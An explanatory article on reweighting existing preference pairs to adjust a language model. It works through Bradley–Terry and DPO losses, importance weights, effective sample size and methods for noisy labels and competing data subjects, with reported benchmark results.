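# Reweighting existing preference data as an alternative to retraining a language model

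## Preference pairs, pair weights and what counts as retraining

Developers first train a large language model on a very large body of writing, then adjust it so that its answers suit the people who will use it. Much of this second stage, known as preference training, relies on records in which somebody compared two answers to the same prompt and marked one as better. Reweighting preference data means changing how much each record counts without changing the record itself. A developer might let a physician's comparisons count three times on medical prompts, or let comparisons that look careless count for half.

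Reweighting existing preference pairs is appealing because new comparisons and new training runs on a large model cost money, while changing a weight only means editing a number in a file. But the new weight doesn't affect the model's answers until some procedure applies it to the model. These procedures differ greatly in cost, and some include a full training run.

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) defines the standard dataset as a collection of these triplets. For its dialogue experiments, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used a well-known collection of 170,000 conversations from the AI company Anthropic. Each conversation ends with two machine-written responses and a label that records which one a person preferred, but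 not how strongly. A pair weight w_i is a zero or positive number added to pair i that sets how much the pair counts relative to the others.

### From comparisons to rewards

Most methods connect labels to scores through the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a person choosing answer y₁ over answer y₂ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

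P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so comparisons can determine only the differences in reward between answers to a prompt.

A reward model is a neural network r_φ, with adjustable parameters φ, that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number. Developers often build it from the language model itself, adding a final layer with a single output. They then look for the φ that makes the recorded labels as probable as possible. With pair weights, this means minimising the weighted Bradley–Terry loss:

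L(φ) = −Σ_i w_i · log σ( r_φ(x_i, y_i⁺) − r_φ(x_i, y_i⁻) )

The sum runs over all pairs. A pair adds almost nothing to the loss when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one, and it adds more as that gap shrinks or reverses. Setting every weight w_i to 1 gives the ordinary loss.

A pair with weight 3 adds three times its term to the sum, the same as three identical copies of the pair. The *Glossary of Common Terms and API Elements* for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, explains sample weights in the same way, with two caveats. Many fitting procedures depend only on the ratios between weights, so weights of 1, 2, 3 and 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 give the same result, but some also depend on the scale. When fitting involves randomness, weighting and copying give the same results on average, but individual runs may differ.

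The second warning matters for language models because they are trained in small random batches. Three copies of a pair will usually land in different batches and cause three small steps, whereas one pair with weight 3 causes a single larger step. The difference can be substantial. *AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) compared two models trained with the same objective, one by weighting each dataset's loss and the other by adapting how often each dataset was sampled. The mixture held 10,000 safety pairs and ten copies of a 250-pair coding set, with each copy treated as a separate task. Loss weighting drew equally from all eleven tasks, so training equivalent to one pass through the data included only about 1,136 safety examples. That model peaked at 90% on a test for non-toxic output, while the one with adaptive sampling quickly came close to 100%.

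### One prompt and a hundred labels

Suppose that 100 people compare the same two answers to the same prompt, a long one and a short one, and that 60 choose the long one. Write d for the reward of the long answer minus the reward of the short one. The loss is then −60 log σ(d) − 40 log σ(−d). It reaches its minimum where σ(d) equals 60/100, which gives

d = ln(60/40) = 0.405

Now a developer who suspects that many raters reward length for its own sake gives each of the 40 dissenting pairs a weight of 3. Those 40 labels count as 120, the total rises to 180, and the minimum moves to σ(d) = 60/180:

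d = ln(60/120) = −0.693

The short answer now has the higher reward, although nobody has collected a new label or altered an old one.

Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, give the general rule. If a share q of the labels favours the first answer, and those labels have weight g⁺ while the others have weight g⁻, the best gap is

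d = ln( q / (1 − q) ) + ln( g⁺ / g⁻ )

In this example, the weighted gap is 0.4055 − 1.0986 = −0.6931. The weights shift the gap by the logarithm of their ratio, so the gap changes sign at a weight of 1.5 on the dissenters' labels, and a weight shared by all 100 labels cancels out.

The rule works in either direction. Qu and colleagues wanted to undo labelling errors, which can require the opposite weights on the same data. Suppose 80 people in 100 really favour the long answer, but random mistakes have flipped a third of the labels. The recorded split is again 60 to 40, and to recover the true gap a developer must give each majority label about 2.67 times the weight of each minority label. The developer cannot tell from the 100 labels alone which explanation is right, and so needs other information to choose the weights.

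### From rewards to a changed language model

A table of rewards is not yet a better language model. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) for the same probability under the reference model, that is, the model before preference training. In the older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left to itself this process would carry the model towards text on which the reward model is unreliable. Developers therefore maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

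E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

E stands for the average over prompts and over the model's own answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is zero only when the two are identical. The positive number β is the strength of the penalty. This objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

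or, leaving out the scaling factor, π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes a few lines. Dividing the objective by −β and gathering the logarithms turns the problem into minimising KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x), where π\* is the right-hand side of the solution. Z(x) does not depend on π, and the divergence is smallest when π equals π\*.

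The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then divides by Z(x) to rescale the result. It is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. Reinforcement learning instead approaches the solution by trial and error.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, reads the formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x). Both answers in a preference pair share a prompt, so Z(x) drops out of the difference between their rewards. Putting that difference into the weighted Bradley–Terry loss yields the weighted DPO loss:

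L(θ) = −Σ_i w_i · log σ( β log[ π_θ(y_i⁺|x_i) / π_ref(y_i⁺|x_i) ] − β log[ π_θ(y_i⁻|x_i) / π_ref(y_i⁻|x_i) ] )

DPO adjusts the language model's parameters, θ, directly, without using a separate reward model or generating answers during training. The quantity β log(π_θ/π_ref) acts as an implicit reward. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) reports a strong linear correlation between implicit rewards and the scores of an explicit reward model.

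Pair weights may be fixed numbers, or they may depend on the current state of the model. If they depend on the model, the training code has to treat each weight as a constant when it computes the update, as *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) explains for one such scheme. Otherwise, training could lower the loss by shrinking the pair weights.

DPO became the usual point of comparison because it was simpler than reinforcement learning and did at least as well in the first tests. Rafailov and colleagues' DPO model wrote summaries of Reddit posts that beat human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time, with GPT-4 as judge, compared with 57% for a model trained with reinforcement learning.

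Suppose a reference model is equally likely to give the long answer and the short one, ignoring all other answers. For each reward gap d from the example, the solution above multiplies the odds of the long answer by exp(d/β). At β = 1, that factor is 1.5 with equal weights and 0.5 with the new weights. At β = 0.5, the factors become 2.25 and 0.25.

| Pair weights | Reward gap d | Long answer at β = 1 | Long answer at β = 0.5 | Long answer at β = 0.1 |
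|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.405 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| Weight 3 on the 40 dissenters | −0.693 | 33% | 20% | 0.1% |

The last column shows 0.1 because it was the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, though they used 0.5 for summaries. At 0.1, mild disagreement among raters leaves the model nearly certain that one response is better, and reweighting makes it nearly certain that the other is.

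An even split is not typical, though. If the reference model gives the long answer 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 in favor of that answer. The reweighted gap at β = 1 lowers them to 2 to 1, so the model still gives the long answer two times in three, even though that answer now has the lower reward. At β = 0.5 the two answers are equally likely. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, state this relation as a theorem and use it to show that even perfect training would leave some pairs in the wrong order. The trained models they examined fell well short of that ideal, and most gave the chosen answer the higher probability in fewer than 60% of pairs.

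The example is also generous in assuming 100 labels for one pair of answers. Chen and colleagues point out that most datasets have a single rater for each pair or release only the majority verdict. With one label there is no dissent, so the best gap is infinite at any positive weight. Weights can then have an effect only through what different pairs have in common, because changing the model's parameters for one prompt also changes its answers to others. That influence can fade in a long training run.

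### The weighting already inside DPO

Equal pair weights do not mean that every pair pulls equally hard. Training moves the parameters by gradient steps, small adjustments in the direction that lowers the loss. In DPO the size of a pair's pull includes the factor

w_i · σ( r̂(x_i, y_i⁻) − r̂(x_i, y_i⁺) )

where r̂ is the implicit reward. At the start the model equals the reference model, all implicit rewards are zero, and the second factor is 0.5 for every pair. Later on, a pair whose rejected answer leads by 2 has a factor of 0.88, and one whose chosen answer leads by 2 has a factor of 0.12. DPO thus gives more force to pairs that the model ranks wrongly, and a developer's weights multiply this built-in factor. A weight of 3 on the well-ranked pair yields 0.36, still less than half the pull of the badly ranked pair at weight 1.

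"Wrongly" here refers to the implicit reward, which measures change relative to the reference model. A model can rank the two answers correctly by that measure and still give the rejected answer the higher probability.

Rafailov and colleagues thought the factor important, because a naive version without it could make the model's text degenerate. Later work is less favourable. Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely reverses a wrong ranking, despite the extra weight it gives such pairs. *ROPO* (2024) adds that the factor may amplify labelling errors, since a good model will disagree with a wrong label. In *FocalPO*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) reduced the weight of badly ranked pairs instead. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-Instruct, their version won 49.8% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark against 47.5% for DPO, and 34.6% against 33.1% on the harder Arena-Hard. A variant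 that put more emphasis on the badly ranked pairs did worse than DPO. These are small margins on two small models, but they are relevant to anyone who plans to give "difficult" pairs more weight.

### Three meanings of "without retraining"

Strictly speaking, retraining is any new run of gradient steps on the language model itself. Papers and product descriptions use "without retraining" more loosely, to describe at least three different ways of saving work.

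In its loosest use, "alternative to retraining" refers to reusing the data. The developer keeps the old pairs, assigns new weights, and runs DPO again from the reference model. This is weighted training, and it saves only annotation. It can take more compute than an ordinary run. AutoMixAlign, for example, finds its dataset weights using a specialist model for each task, and Corrado and colleagues put the total compute at the equivalent of two DPO runs.

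A developer can also combine already trained models in new proportions. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, keep both the reference model and one preference-trained model, and mix their predictions for each next word with an adjustable coefficient λ. The mixture approximates a model trained with penalty β/λ instead of β, so a developer can try many penalty strengths after a single training run, but each answer takes twice the time and memory. In the example, setting λ = 2 would take the model from 60% long answers to 69%. No positive λ would take it to 33%, because the penalty affects the size of a reward gap but not its direction. To change the relative weight of the 60 and the 40 afterwards, a developer would need models trained on different portions of the data.

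In the strict sense, avoiding retraining means taking no gradient steps. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts such methods by when they intervene. Some change the prompt before the model starts to answer, for instance by adding examples. Others alter the model's internal activations or word probabilities while it writes, and others filter or revise the finished text. Prompt methods work even on models available only through a paid interface, but the prompt must fit in the model's context window. Methods that act during generation often need access to the model's internals.

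Methods described as "training-free" can still depend on training done elsewhere. Pan and colleagues' survey, for example, includes methods that combine a frozen model with another that has already been through preference training. Best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and returns the one a reward model scores highest, also leaves the language model frozen, but the reward model must be trained, and retrained when the pair weights change. Sampling also takes considerable computation at answer time. In Rafailov and colleagues' dialogue test, the benefit levelled off only at 128 answers per prompt, and DPO did about as well or better with one.

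| Meaning | New labels | Computation | Waiting time | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pairs, new weighted run | Saved | Not saved | Not saved | A full training run and access to the parameters |
| Parts trained once, recombined later | Saved | Saved after the first runs | Saved after the first runs | Separately trained parts, storage, and sometimes two models running for each answer |
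| No gradient step at all | Saved if the existing pairs suffice | Saved in training, partly spent on each answer | Saved before use, sometimes added to each answer | Space in the prompt, access to internals, or extra processing of answers |

Evidence that a method avoids a training run is often no evidence that changing the pair weights improves a model. Pan and colleagues cite URIAL, a method that brought untuned models close to fine-tuned ones with three worked examples and one fixed instruction in the prompt. URIAL required no training, but it also involved no pair weights. In the FocalPO experiments, changing the pair weights improved the models, but each improvement took a complete training run.

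## Choosing the weights

Developers cannot tell from the labels alone which weights are right, so researchers have looked for ways to compute them from other sources: the language model's own probabilities, a small sample of pairs from the intended users, a set of trusted labels, or the losses of models each trained on a single subject. The source a developer needs depends on what is wrong with the data.

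### Answers that another model wrote

The answers in a reused preference dataset usually come from other models. The two-answer version of UltraFeedback, a popular collection, has about 63,000 pairs written by models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. A small model trained on these pairs learns to choose between texts it would hardly ever write. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, so such data is called off-policy, and answers from the model itself are called on-policy.

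*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed weights that make off-policy pairs resemble on-policy ones. The method, weighted preference optimization, derives these weights from an imaginary procedure in which the current model writes two answers to a prompt from the dataset, and the pair is kept only if the dataset contains exactly that pair, with its label. This procedure is impractical because the model would almost never reproduce a pair word for word. But the probability of drawing a given pair is proportional to π_θ(y⁺|x) · π_θ(y⁻|x), so weighting each existing pair by that product gives the same average loss as the imaginary procedure.

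The raw product of the token probabilities is useless in practice. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model writes in. If each token has a probability of 0.5, an answer of 200 tokens has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, and one ten tokens longer would count about a thousand times less. Zhou and colleagues instead use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.5 for both answers. With this change, the exact derivation no longer holds, because pairs no longer count in proportion to how often the model would write them.

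They make one more correction. A model is more confident on some prompts than on others, so even its own answers would get unequal weights. WPO therefore divides each token's probability by the probability that a randomly drawn token would have on average:

w(x, y) = exp( (1/|y|) · Σ_t log [ π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) / Σ_v π_θ(v | x, y_<t)² ] )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, y_<t is the text before token t, and v runs over the model's vocabulary. The pair weight is w(x, y⁺) · w(x, y⁻). If the model gives two candidate tokens 50% each, the denominator is 0.5 and either token scores 1. If it gives them 90% and 10%, the denominator is 0.82 and the scores are 1.10 and 0.12. The training code recomputes the weights at every step from probabilities that DPO needs anyway, so WPO requires no extra data and no second model.

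In 2024, WPO's gains over DPO looked substantial. Zhou and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback and measured their win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for the judge's bias towards long answers. Using WPO instead of DPO raised the win rate from 20.6% to 24.4% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-Instruct. These are averages of five runs, with standard deviations of up to 1.4 points. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 harder questions, the average score barely changed (7.36 to 7.37 for Mistral, and 8.10 to 8.14 for Llama), although the judge preferred WPO's answers to DPO's in 60% and 58% of direct comparisons. Without the correction for confidence, the Mistral model's gain on AlpacaEval fell from 3.8 points to 1.4.

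Training on new answers helped far more than reweighting the existing ones. When the training set combined fresh answers from the model with answers from GPT-4 Turbo, plain DPO reached 37.9% for Mistral and 44.2% for Llama. WPO then added 4.1 points for Mistral but only 1.6 for Llama, and the Llama gain is about the size of the variation between runs. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their weighting does not close the gap with on-policy data.

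Weighting by the probability of the rejected answer alone worked about as well as the full formula, while weighting by the probability of the chosen answer alone usually did worse than DPO. A plausible reason is that the good answers to which the model assigns low probability are often the ones it could learn most from, and this weighting reduces their influence.

A later comparison is less encouraging, though it concerns speech. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* trained a 300-million-parameter speech model on pairs whose chosen answers were recordings of human speakers, an extreme case of answers the model didn't produce itself. Before this training, the model got 3.87% of words wrong. At β = 0.1, the error rate rose to 4.59% with DPO and 4.81% with WPO. At β = 0.01, the value in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, it rose to 29.78% with DPO and 25.57% with WPO. One speech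 model cannot overturn the results on text, but it does show that a weight based on the model's probabilities gives no protection when the pairs themselves are unsuitable. A developer can check for this before training. If nearly all the weights are close to zero, the answers are too different from what the model writes, and fresh answers are the better choice.

### Users who differ from the data

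Suppose a developer has 900 general pairs and 100 medical ones, and expects half of the users' prompts to be medical. Medical pairs make up 10% of the data distribution and 50% of the target distribution. The importance weight is the ratio of the two, 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a medical pair and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for a general one. With these weights, the average loss over the existing data equals the average loss over the target:

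E_data[ w(z) · ℓ(z) ] = E_target[ ℓ(z) ], with w(z) = p_target(z) / p_data(z)

Here z is a preference pair, including its prompt and label, and ℓ is the DPO loss. The equation holds only if the data include every kind of pair that the target includes. For example, if the target includes medical pairs and the dataset has none, no choice of weights can correct for their absence.

In this example the developer can find the weights by counting. Real datasets often have no subject labels, and users may differ from the data in their prompts, the answers they see or their preferences. *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift* (Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method, IW-DPO, that handles all three kinds of difference at once, without requiring the developer to know which one is present. It also needs a validation set, which is a small number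 of labelled pairs drawn from the target distribution.

IW-DPO reduces each preference pair to one or two numbers and compares their distributions in the training and validation sets, because nobody can reliably estimate the probability of whole texts under two distributions. In a poster by Lodkaew and colleagues, these numbers are either the pair's current DPO loss or the implicit rewards of its two answers. If 20% of validation pairs but only 10% of training pairs have a loss between 0.6 and 0.7, training pairs in that range should get a weight of about 2. The code recomputes the losses and weights as the model changes.

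With this shortcut, all implicit rewards start at zero, so the two sets look identical at first and every weight is 1. The weights can become informative only after the model has changed. Two pairs with equal losses also get equal weights, even if their subjects differ.

Lodkaew and colleagues tested three situations. In the first, the training data mixed harmless and harmful answers, while the target contained only harmless ones. The second mixed science fiction with science and targeted science. The third mixed labels reflecting American and Indian culture and targeted the Indian ones. IW-DPO improved the win rate over DPO by about 4% overall, with a smaller gain in the cultural case. The implicit rewards separated relevant from irrelevant pairs more clearly than the loss did. Performance declined as the difference between data and target grew, although a large difference is the main reason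 to use importance weights.

A more direct way to estimate the ratio is to train a classifier to tell target pairs from training pairs. If the classifier puts the chance that a pair comes from the target sample at c, the importance weight is

w = c/(1 − c) · n_data/n_target

With 10,000 training pairs, 500 target pairs and c = 20%, the weight is 0.25 × 20 = 5. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also uses classifiers to score how well each training sample matches the target distribution. A developer who has only unlabelled prompts from the intended users can still train a classifier on them, but the weights will then correct the mix of subjects and not differences in which responses people prefer.

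A classifier may also learn something trivial, such as that every prompt from one source ends with a full stop. The highest-weighted pairs then share a format rather than a subject. Reading the top fifty pairs takes a few minutes and will usually reveal this.

### What unequal weights cost

Correct importance weights still make a dataset smaller in effect. Writing the weights in the medical example as 1 and 9, which have the same ratio as 0.56 and 5, puts half of the total weight on 100 pairs. Any accident in those 100 labels now matters nine times as much. The effective sample size measures the loss:

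n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

If 900 pairs have weight 1 and 100 pairs have weight 9, the weights sum to 1,800 and their squares sum to 9,000, so the effective sample size is n_eff = 1,800²/9,000 = 360. The 1,000 weighted pairs provide as much information as 360 equally weighted ones.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If the pairs contribute independent quantities, each with variance s², a weighted average has variance s² · Σw²/(Σw)², while an ordinary average of n pairs has variance s²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives n_eff. For the 100 labels on long and short answers, a weight of 3 on the 40 dissenters gives an effective sample of 77. If every weight is 0 or 1, n_eff equals the number of pairs kept.

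n_eff is a rough guide, because pairs in a real dataset are neither independent nor equally noisy, and a neural network is not an average. It also does not measure whether the weights are right. Equal weights always give the highest possible n_eff, but using them in this example would mean ignoring half of the users' needs.

The usual remedy for a low n_eff is clipping, which means putting a ceiling on the weights:

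| Ceiling on the weight | Effective sample size | Medical share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| None (weight 9) | 360 | 50% |
| 5 | 576 | 36% |
| 3 | 800 | 25% |
| 1 (equal weights) | 1,000 | 10% |

Each step down the table makes the result more stable but moves it further from the target. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) multiplies a DPO-type loss by an importance ratio to stop the model's quality from falling as it drifts from the reference model. It makes this trade-off by clipping the ratio at a maximum value to limit the variance.

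As a separate step, the developer normalises the weights by dividing each one by their mean, so that they average 1. This changes neither the ratios between weights nor n_eff, but keeps the overall size of the training steps comparable with an unweighted run. For example, if 10% of the examples have weight 9 and the rest have weight 1, the mean is 1.8. Without normalising, a developer could mistake the effect of larger steps for the effect of better weights. True importance weights average 1 over the data by definition, so an average far from 1 before normalising is a sign that the estimate is wrong.

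The weights should be normalised by their mean over the whole dataset. If the code instead normalises within random batches of eight pairs, the general pairs get the entire update in the about 43% of batches that contain no medical pair. Averaged over all batches, the medical share drops from the intended 50% to 36%, even without a ceiling on the weights.

### Labels that are wrong

A pair with a high loss may be a hard case that deserves more training, or its label may be wrong. Robust optimisation methods assume it is a hard case. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) deals with preferences that vary by region or group. Its method trains for the least favourable distribution within a chosen distance of the data, so the developer must choose the distance but does not need a sample from the target distribution.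 When the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the least favourable distribution gives each pair a weight that grows exponentially with its loss. If many of the high losses come from labelling errors, this is the wrong weighting, because it gives the mislabelled pairs more influence.

*DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that between 20% and 40% of preference labels are noisy, depending on the task. Its two-stage method for training reward models is meant to distinguish hard cases from bad labels.

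The first stage sets a provisional weight. DORM runs the reward model several times on the same answer while randomly switching off parts of the network. The variance of the predictions, u, measures how unsure the model is. The disagreement, q, is the distance between the label and the average prediction, divided by the range of the predictions. The provisional weight is

w⁰ = exp( u − γq )

where γ sets how strongly disagreement counts. Suppose the label is a rating of 4 and the average prediction is 3. If five runs gave 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4, then u = 0.5 and q = 0.5, and with γ = 1 the weight is 1. If they gave 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2, then u = 0.02 and q = 2.5, and the weight is 0.08. The error is one point in both cases, but only in the second was the model sure of itself.

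In the second stage DORM adjusts the weights so that a model trained with them does well on a validation set of trusted labels:

minimise over w: L_val( θ\*(w) ) + κ · Σ_i (w_i − w_i⁰)², where θ\*(w) minimises Σ_i w_i · L_train(θ, i)

The second term, with strength κ, keeps the weights near their provisional values. This is a bilevel problem, with one optimisation inside another, and solving it directly would take a complete training run for every set of weights. Zhang and colleagues instead train two copies of the reward model side by side, one on the weighted training data alone and one on the validation set as well. If a dataset's loss is higher for the copy that also fits the validation set, the dataset conflicts with the trusted labels, and its weight is reduced. This method raised the time for one pass through the data from 2.4 to 3.5 hours.

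Zhang and colleagues measured each stage on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks pairs of answers correctly. Unweighted training scored 85.3%, the provisional weights alone 86.4%, the bilevel search alone 89.1%, and both together 90.2%. The comparison is fair because the runs without the search had the 3,500 validation examples added to their training data. A language model trained with DPO on labels from the improved reward model won 61.2% of comparisons against one that had used labels from the unweighted reward model, as judged by a separate reward model.

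Zhang and colleagues tested DORM on rated answers, not preference pairs. To save computation, they gave one weight to each of their five datasets instead of weighting individual examples. They therefore tested DORM only as a way to choose a mixture of datasets, and the gains do not show that it can find individual bad labels.

The weights are hard to interpret. During training, the weight of HelpSteer2, a collection of human ratings, rose from 0.26 to 0.32, while the weight of OffsetBias fell from 0.16 to 0.06. Zhang and colleagues take the fall as a sign of noisy or less reliable data. But OffsetBias is meant to correct the biases of automatic judges, so its weight would also fall if the validation set contained few examples of those biases. This kind of search carries any gap or error in the validation set into the weights, and good scores on the same set will not reveal the problem.

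*Reliability-Weighted DPO* manages without trusted labels. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair an unknown reliability ρ_i between 0 and 1 and write the probability of the recorded label as

ρ_i · p_i + (1 − ρ_i) · (1 − p_i)

where p_i is the model's own probability that the chosen answer is better. A reliability of 1 gives ordinary DPO, 0.5 makes the pair irrelevant, and 0 swaps the two answers. Reliability therefore does more than a pair weight, which can shrink a pair's influence to nothing but cannot reverse it.

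If each pair's reliability ρ_i could vary freely, training could discount any label that the model contradicts. A penalty on −log ρ_i prevents this. The penalty rises steeply at first, so reliability stays at exactly 1 for pairs whose labels the model matches or only mildly contradicts. It then levels off, so the reliability of a strongly contradicted pair can fall a long way with a limited penalty. The procedure starts with an ordinary DPO run. It then measures each pair's reward gap in units of the typical spread, updates the reliabilities by a formula, trains further with them, and repeats these steps. In the language-model experiments, the threshold for lowering a pair's reliability was a contradiction of 0.85 units. On the first pass, a pair that the model contradicts by 2 units gets a reliability of 0.66.

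Luo and colleagues first prove a limit that applies to every method with one label per pair. Even someone who knew the true rewards, and initially thought each label was equally likely to be correct or reversed, would misjudge a label with probability 1/(1 + exp(|d|)), where d is the true reward gap between the two answers. This probability is 27% for a gap of 1 and 0.7% for a gap of 5, so on close calls nobody can reliably tell an error from an honest minority opinion. Judging every label correctly requires gaps larger than roughly the logarithm of the number of pairs, which is about 10 for 20,000 pairs. At that gap, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that fewer than one rater in 10,000 would choose the worse answer.

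Luo and colleagues prove that, for pairs above that limit, the method finds the right direction of preference and identifies the reversed labels, even when a fixed share of labels is wrong. The proof assumes that the reward gap is a weighted sum of fixed features, that each label is either faithful or reversed, that preferences become more clear-cut as the data grow, and that the initial DPO run points roughly the right way. The last assumption can fail when the errors follow a pattern, for instance if raters consistently mislabel one kind of prompt. The first assumption does not hold for a language model, and they add that the settings they used for one fall outside their theorems. With those settings no suspect pair drops below 0.5, so the method weakens pairs but never reverses them.

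The experiment used about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with some labels flipped at random, to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives the win rate, as judged by a reward model, against a model trained by DPO on the unflipped labels. The comparison methods include rDPO, which corrects the loss for a known overall error rate, and PLC-DPO, which mixes each label with its reverse according to how strongly the model disagrees with it.

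| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability-Weighted DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Reliability-Weighted DPO did not get worse as label errors increased, and with 30% of labels flipped, it scored about 20 points higher than DPO. Yet it flagged only 30–31% of the flipped labels, along with 11–13% of the correct ones, and at most half of its flags were right. In simulations that met most of the theory's assumptions, and in which only clear-cut pairs had wrong labels, it flagged 95% of the wrong labels and 0.8% of the correct ones.

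PLC-DPO makes the explanation harder still, because it spread its corrections evenly over flipped and sound pairs yet had practically the same win rates as the other method. Both methods also beat DPO when Luo and colleagues had flipped no pairs. UltraFeedback may already contain labeling errors, or both methods may help by limiting how much the model learns from pairs that contradict it, whether or not the labels are correct. The win rates don't show which explanation is correct. The difference may not matter to a developer who wants a more robust model, but it matters to anyone who plans to delete the flagged pairs or dismiss the raters who supplied them.

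Errors in such weights tend to be systematic. A group whose preferences differ from the majority's will often contradict the model, so its labels will look unreliable. If the flags cluster on certain raters, languages or subjects, the flagged labels probably reflect disagreement rather than mistakes, and a separate weight for each annotator may work better.

Filtering is the simplest scheme, since it gives each pair a weight of 0 or 1. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, keep pairs whose two answers differ clearly in reward, and report more accurate reward models and better-aligned language models in tests on three open models. Zhang and colleagues object that filters based on reward scores may throw out informative examples near the boundary between good and bad. Luo and colleagues' limit helps explain both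 positions, because a single label is least informative on close pairs, but the model also has the most left to learn from them. Collecting more labels on those pairs would resolve this conflict, which no choice of weights can do.

Some methods weight individual tokens within a pair, because a rejected answer may be sound except for one wrong word. *TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) estimates an importance weight for each token, which generally means comparing the probabilities that two different models give it. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second model by ranking the token probabilities within a batch and reducing the weight of tokens whose ranks suggest a labelling error. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks the model being trained which answer is better and takes the weights from its attention,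 a measure of how much each token contributes to that judgment. This method needs two extra passes per pair, and it beat SimPO, a strong relative of DPO, by up to 4% on AlpacaEval. Many of the most heavily weighted tokens were words such as "Yes", "No", "True" and "False", which suggests that the weights partly reflect the form of the question put to the model. The token weights of each answer add up to its length, so they shift emphasis within a pair but don't determine how much the pair should count relative to others.

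### Subjects that compete

Pooling several datasets implicitly weights each one by its size. In a pool of 60,000 chat pairs and 10,000 coding pairs, chat counts six times as much as coding. Giving each subject the same total weight removes the effect of size, but easy subjects then get as much training as hard ones. AutoMixAlign, discussed earlier, instead adjusts the weights according to the model's progress.

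Corrado and colleagues first train a specialist model on each dataset and record its loss on every pair. The excess loss of a pair is the amount by which the general model's loss exceeds the specialist's, or zero if it does not. Training then solves

minimise over θ, maximise over α: Σ_k α_k · (average excess loss on subject k)

where the weights α_k are at least zero and add up to 1. In the version that weights the loss, the code multiplies each α_k after every batch by exp(η · excess loss), with η a step size, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Starting from equal weights, with excess losses of 0.3 and 0.1 and η = 1, one update gives 0.55 and 0.45. The other version uses the α_k as the probabilities of drawing from each dataset.

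Subtracting the specialist's loss partly resolves the ambiguity of high losses. Contradictory labels raise the specialist's loss too, so a noisy subject does not automatically get more weight. But each specialist trains on its data three times, and its loss is measured on the same pairs. A specialist that has memorised some wrong labels will have a low loss on them, which gives the general model a target it should not reach.

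The results below are averages over several benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter model, in per cent.

| Subjects | All pairs pooled | Subjects sampled equally | AutoMixAlign, loss weights | AutoMixAlign, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat and coding | 35.1 | 35.5 | 41.8 | 40.2 |
| Chat and safety | 49.4 | 53.2 | 53.5 | 53.8 |
| Chat, coding and safety | 51.0 | 45.0 | 54.4 | 53.2 |

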